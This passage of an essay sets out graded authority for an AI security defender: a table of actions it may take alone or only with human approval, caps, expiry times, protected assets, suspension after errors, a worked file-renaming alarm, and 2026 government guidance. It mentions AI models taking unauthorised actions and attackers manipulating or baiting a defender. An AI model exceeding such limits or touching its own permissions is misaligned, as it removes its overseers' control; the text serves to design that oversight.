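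The framework's best feature is that anything not on the list needs a person. But an empty change schedule looks the same whether staff planned nothing or forgot to record their work, so a rule that lowers the AI's authority when information is missing won't catch every unrecorded migration. The states are also easy to misapply. Kang and colleagues cite freezing an account used by a critical program as an example of a high-impact action, yet they class the whole response in the first incident as reversible, even though it included such a freeze. An organisation should grade a combined response by its most serious part. The framework has so far been an exercise on paper, with no measurements from a working security team.

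### Suggested authority for each action

The table below applies graded autonomy to a company like the one in the running example. The grades are suggestions, and a hospital or a bank would change several of them.

| Action | Scope | Reversibility | Cost if wrong | Suggested authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | Traffic to and from that address | Seconds | Usually small, but large if it belongs to a key supplier | Alone; expires after an hour |
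| Pause one program | One job on one machine | Seconds, if the program tolerates a pause | Small | Alone, except for listed programs |
| Isolate one employee's computer | One person | Minutes | A few hours of lost work | Alone; review within an hour |
| Suspend one employee's account | One person, on every system | Minutes | A few hours of lost work | Alone, except for administrators |
| Isolate a server with a working backup | A brief interruption for users | Minutes to hours | Moderate | Alone, after checking the change schedule; review within 15 minutes |
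| Isolate the only server for a service | Everyone who uses the service | Hours | Severe | One person; if nobody answers in ten minutes, alone with independent confirmation |
| Freeze an account that software uses | Every program that logs in with it | Seconds to undo, perhaps hours to recover | Moderate to severe | One person |
| Change an access rule or revoke accounts across the organisation | Hundreds of machines or people, perhaps including the repair staff | Hours to days | Severe | Two people |
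| Wipe a machine or delete files | Data and evidence | Perhaps impossible | Permanent | One person, after making a copy |
| Isolate an industrial control network | Machinery and the people near it | Depends on the process; restarting may take days | Injury or physical damage | The plant's operators; the defender only alerts |

Reversibility here means how quickly users get their service back. That can take far longer than undoing the command, as it did in Railway's outage.

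The last row differs from the others because an industrial control network connects the computers that run physical equipment, such as pumps or furnaces. Cutting it off may leave operators unable to monitor a process that is still running. A defender cannot tell from network traffic whether a furnace is safe to leave unattended. Some plants can run safely without their link to the office network, and their engineers could test that one disconnection and approve it in advance.

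### Limits on every row

Permission to take an action once does not determine how many times the defender may repeat it. Five limits cover repetition and changing conditions. Ordinary software outside the AI model should enforce them, so that neither a mistaken model nor an attacker who manipulates it can lift them.

An AI defender should have a cap on how many servers it can disconnect alone, both within each group and across the company. A group's cap depends on its spare capacity, so the earlier group of four running at 60 per cent could lose only one. The company-wide cap should be high enough that ordinary work rarely reaches it. A company that averages two justified disconnections a day, at unrelated times, would have three or more in the same clock hour about four times in five years. A cap of two an hour would therefore rarely interfere, but it would stop a defender that had begun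 disconnecting everything. An attacker could use decoys to exhaust the cap, so the system should alert a person who can raise it when it is reached.

Every action needs an end time, or temporary blocks will accumulate until nobody remembers their purpose. What happens at that time should depend on whether ending the action too early or keeping it too long would do more harm. A block on an outside address can lapse. An isolated server with a working backup can stay isolated until someone has reviewed it. If the server has no backup and the review is late, a second person should be called.

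The defender must never touch the login system, backups, logs, the emergency repair path, medical equipment, control networks or its own permissions. Attackers will try to hide in these assets, so each needs closer monitoring and a person on call who can isolate it.

An AI defender should have less authority to act alone when a backup is down or traffic is unusually heavy, so each action should then move to a stricter grade. This copies the relays that vote on whether to trip only when the grid is under stress. The change should happen automatically, because staff dealing with a failed backup will be focused on that problem.

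The number of errors that should suspend an AI defender's authority to act alone depends on how many the organisation expects. If it has accepted that half of the defender's isolations will be wrong, three wrong ones in a row will occur by chance one time in eight. If it expects one in twenty to be wrong, the chance is one in 8,000, and something has probably broken. Repeated errors with the same unexplained cause justify suspension whatever the expected error rate. Because an attacker could provoke errors to get the defender suspended, the suspension should cover only the action and type of asset involved, and a person should take over those decisions at once.

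### The renamed files, with and without a backup

At three in the morning, the defender detects a program renaming files in bulk on the application server. The change schedule is empty because staff planned a migration but forgot to record it. Based on past alarms of this kind, the chance of a real attack is about 9 per cent.

Suppose the backup server is running. The defender pauses the program, which it may do alone. Ransomware can run under several names, so a pause may not be enough, and the defender also considers isolating the server. With a working backup, the table allows isolation above a threshold of 5 per cent, and the figure here is 9 per cent. This is the first isolation of the hour, so the cap does not apply. The defender isolates the server and calls the analyst on duty.

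The AI defender does not freeze the account that the software uses. The backup server logs in with the same account, so freezing it would stop both servers and turn a brief interruption into an outage. The dependency map has to show that the two servers share an account.

Fifteen minutes later the analyst finds the migration, reconnects the server and lets the program continue. The company records the disconnection as a false trip, which cost about $50,000 by the earlier figures. Disconnecting the server was still the right decision on the evidence available, so the company should fix the change schedule rather than raise the threshold.

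Now suppose the backup server is down for repairs. The alarm and the 9 per cent chance of an attack are unchanged, but isolating the server would stop the service and cost $1.9 million. The threshold for isolating it is 67 per cent. The defender again pauses the program. It also blocks the server's connections to other internal machines, except those needed to handle customers' requests, so that an attack could not easily spread. Staff have already tested these partial blocks. The defender then calls the service's owner and looks for independent evidence.

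The storage system shows that the contents of the renamed files are unchanged, and the decoy files are untouched. Both findings suggest a migration. The owner confirms this eight minutes later, and the program resumes without customers having noticed anything.

If these sources had instead indicated an attack, its probability would have risen to about 82 per cent on the earlier figures, enough to justify isolation even without a backup. The owner could then approve isolation, or the defender could act alone after ten minutes without an answer. The wait might cost about $50,000 if the pause and the partial blocks both failed, which is a reasonable price for avoiding a 9 per cent gamble with a $1.9 million outage.

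In both versions, pausing the migration does little harm if the alarm is false and gives people time to respond if it is real. But a migration tool that can't resume where it stopped could leave a database half moved, so staff need to test pausing and resuming before they let the defender pause a migration.

### What official guidance allows

Government agencies recommend a more cautious approach than the one in the table. In their joint guidance of May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which include the NCSC and the US agencies CISA and NSA, advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They want people to approve any high-impact action before an agent takes it, including system resets and the deletion of critical records. The organisation, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. It should classify them by impact,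 likelihood and reversibility, extend an agent's autonomy in steps, and withdraw it after failures.

For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies suggest approval by several agents. This protects less than it appears to if the agents share a model or read the same log. For high-stakes actions, the agencies also require a person's approval.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports that the NCSC's simplest test is whether an organisation can "understand, monitor or contain an agent's actions". If it can't, the agent is not ready for use. On 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, the NCSC published interim advice. It recommends human oversight, tightly controlled access and sandboxing (confining an agent to a restricted environment), according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for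 Agentic AI Systems*. CIR Magazine adds that organisations should first assess how much autonomy a system needs, and keep an emergency shutdown so that they can "pull the plug". Formal guidance will replace this advice, and the NCSC expects good practice to change as evidence accumulates, the news site DIGIT reports.

The same agency is planning Cyber Shield, whose agents would find weaknesses and defend against them without necessarily needing a person, according to Computer Weekly. The plan is compatible with the interim advice because the advice concerns what organisations can safely run now, while Cyber Shield depends on technology the agency still has to develop. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* lists reliable and explainable AI among the requirements, along with agents that remain under the control of individual organisations.

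For industrial control, the main document is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by CISA and partners in six other countries. CISA and its partners advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. They add that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They also advise operators to compare an AI system's false positives with the base rate of true ones, and to set thresholds at which control returns to conventional automation or to people. Returning control to people works only if staff can still run the plant by hand, and they warn that reliance on AI can erode that skill.

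None of this guidance is binding in itself, and the joint guidance of May 2026 covers AI agents in general, not just defenders. Most of the table is compatible with it if the organisation classes isolating a server with a working backup as a low-risk task, which is arguable. The exception for the only server is not compatible, because it lets the defender take a high-impact action after ten minutes without a reply. An organisation that follows the guidance strictly would delete that exception and pay for someone to be on call all night, which is probably worth the money for a service whose failure costs $1.9 million.
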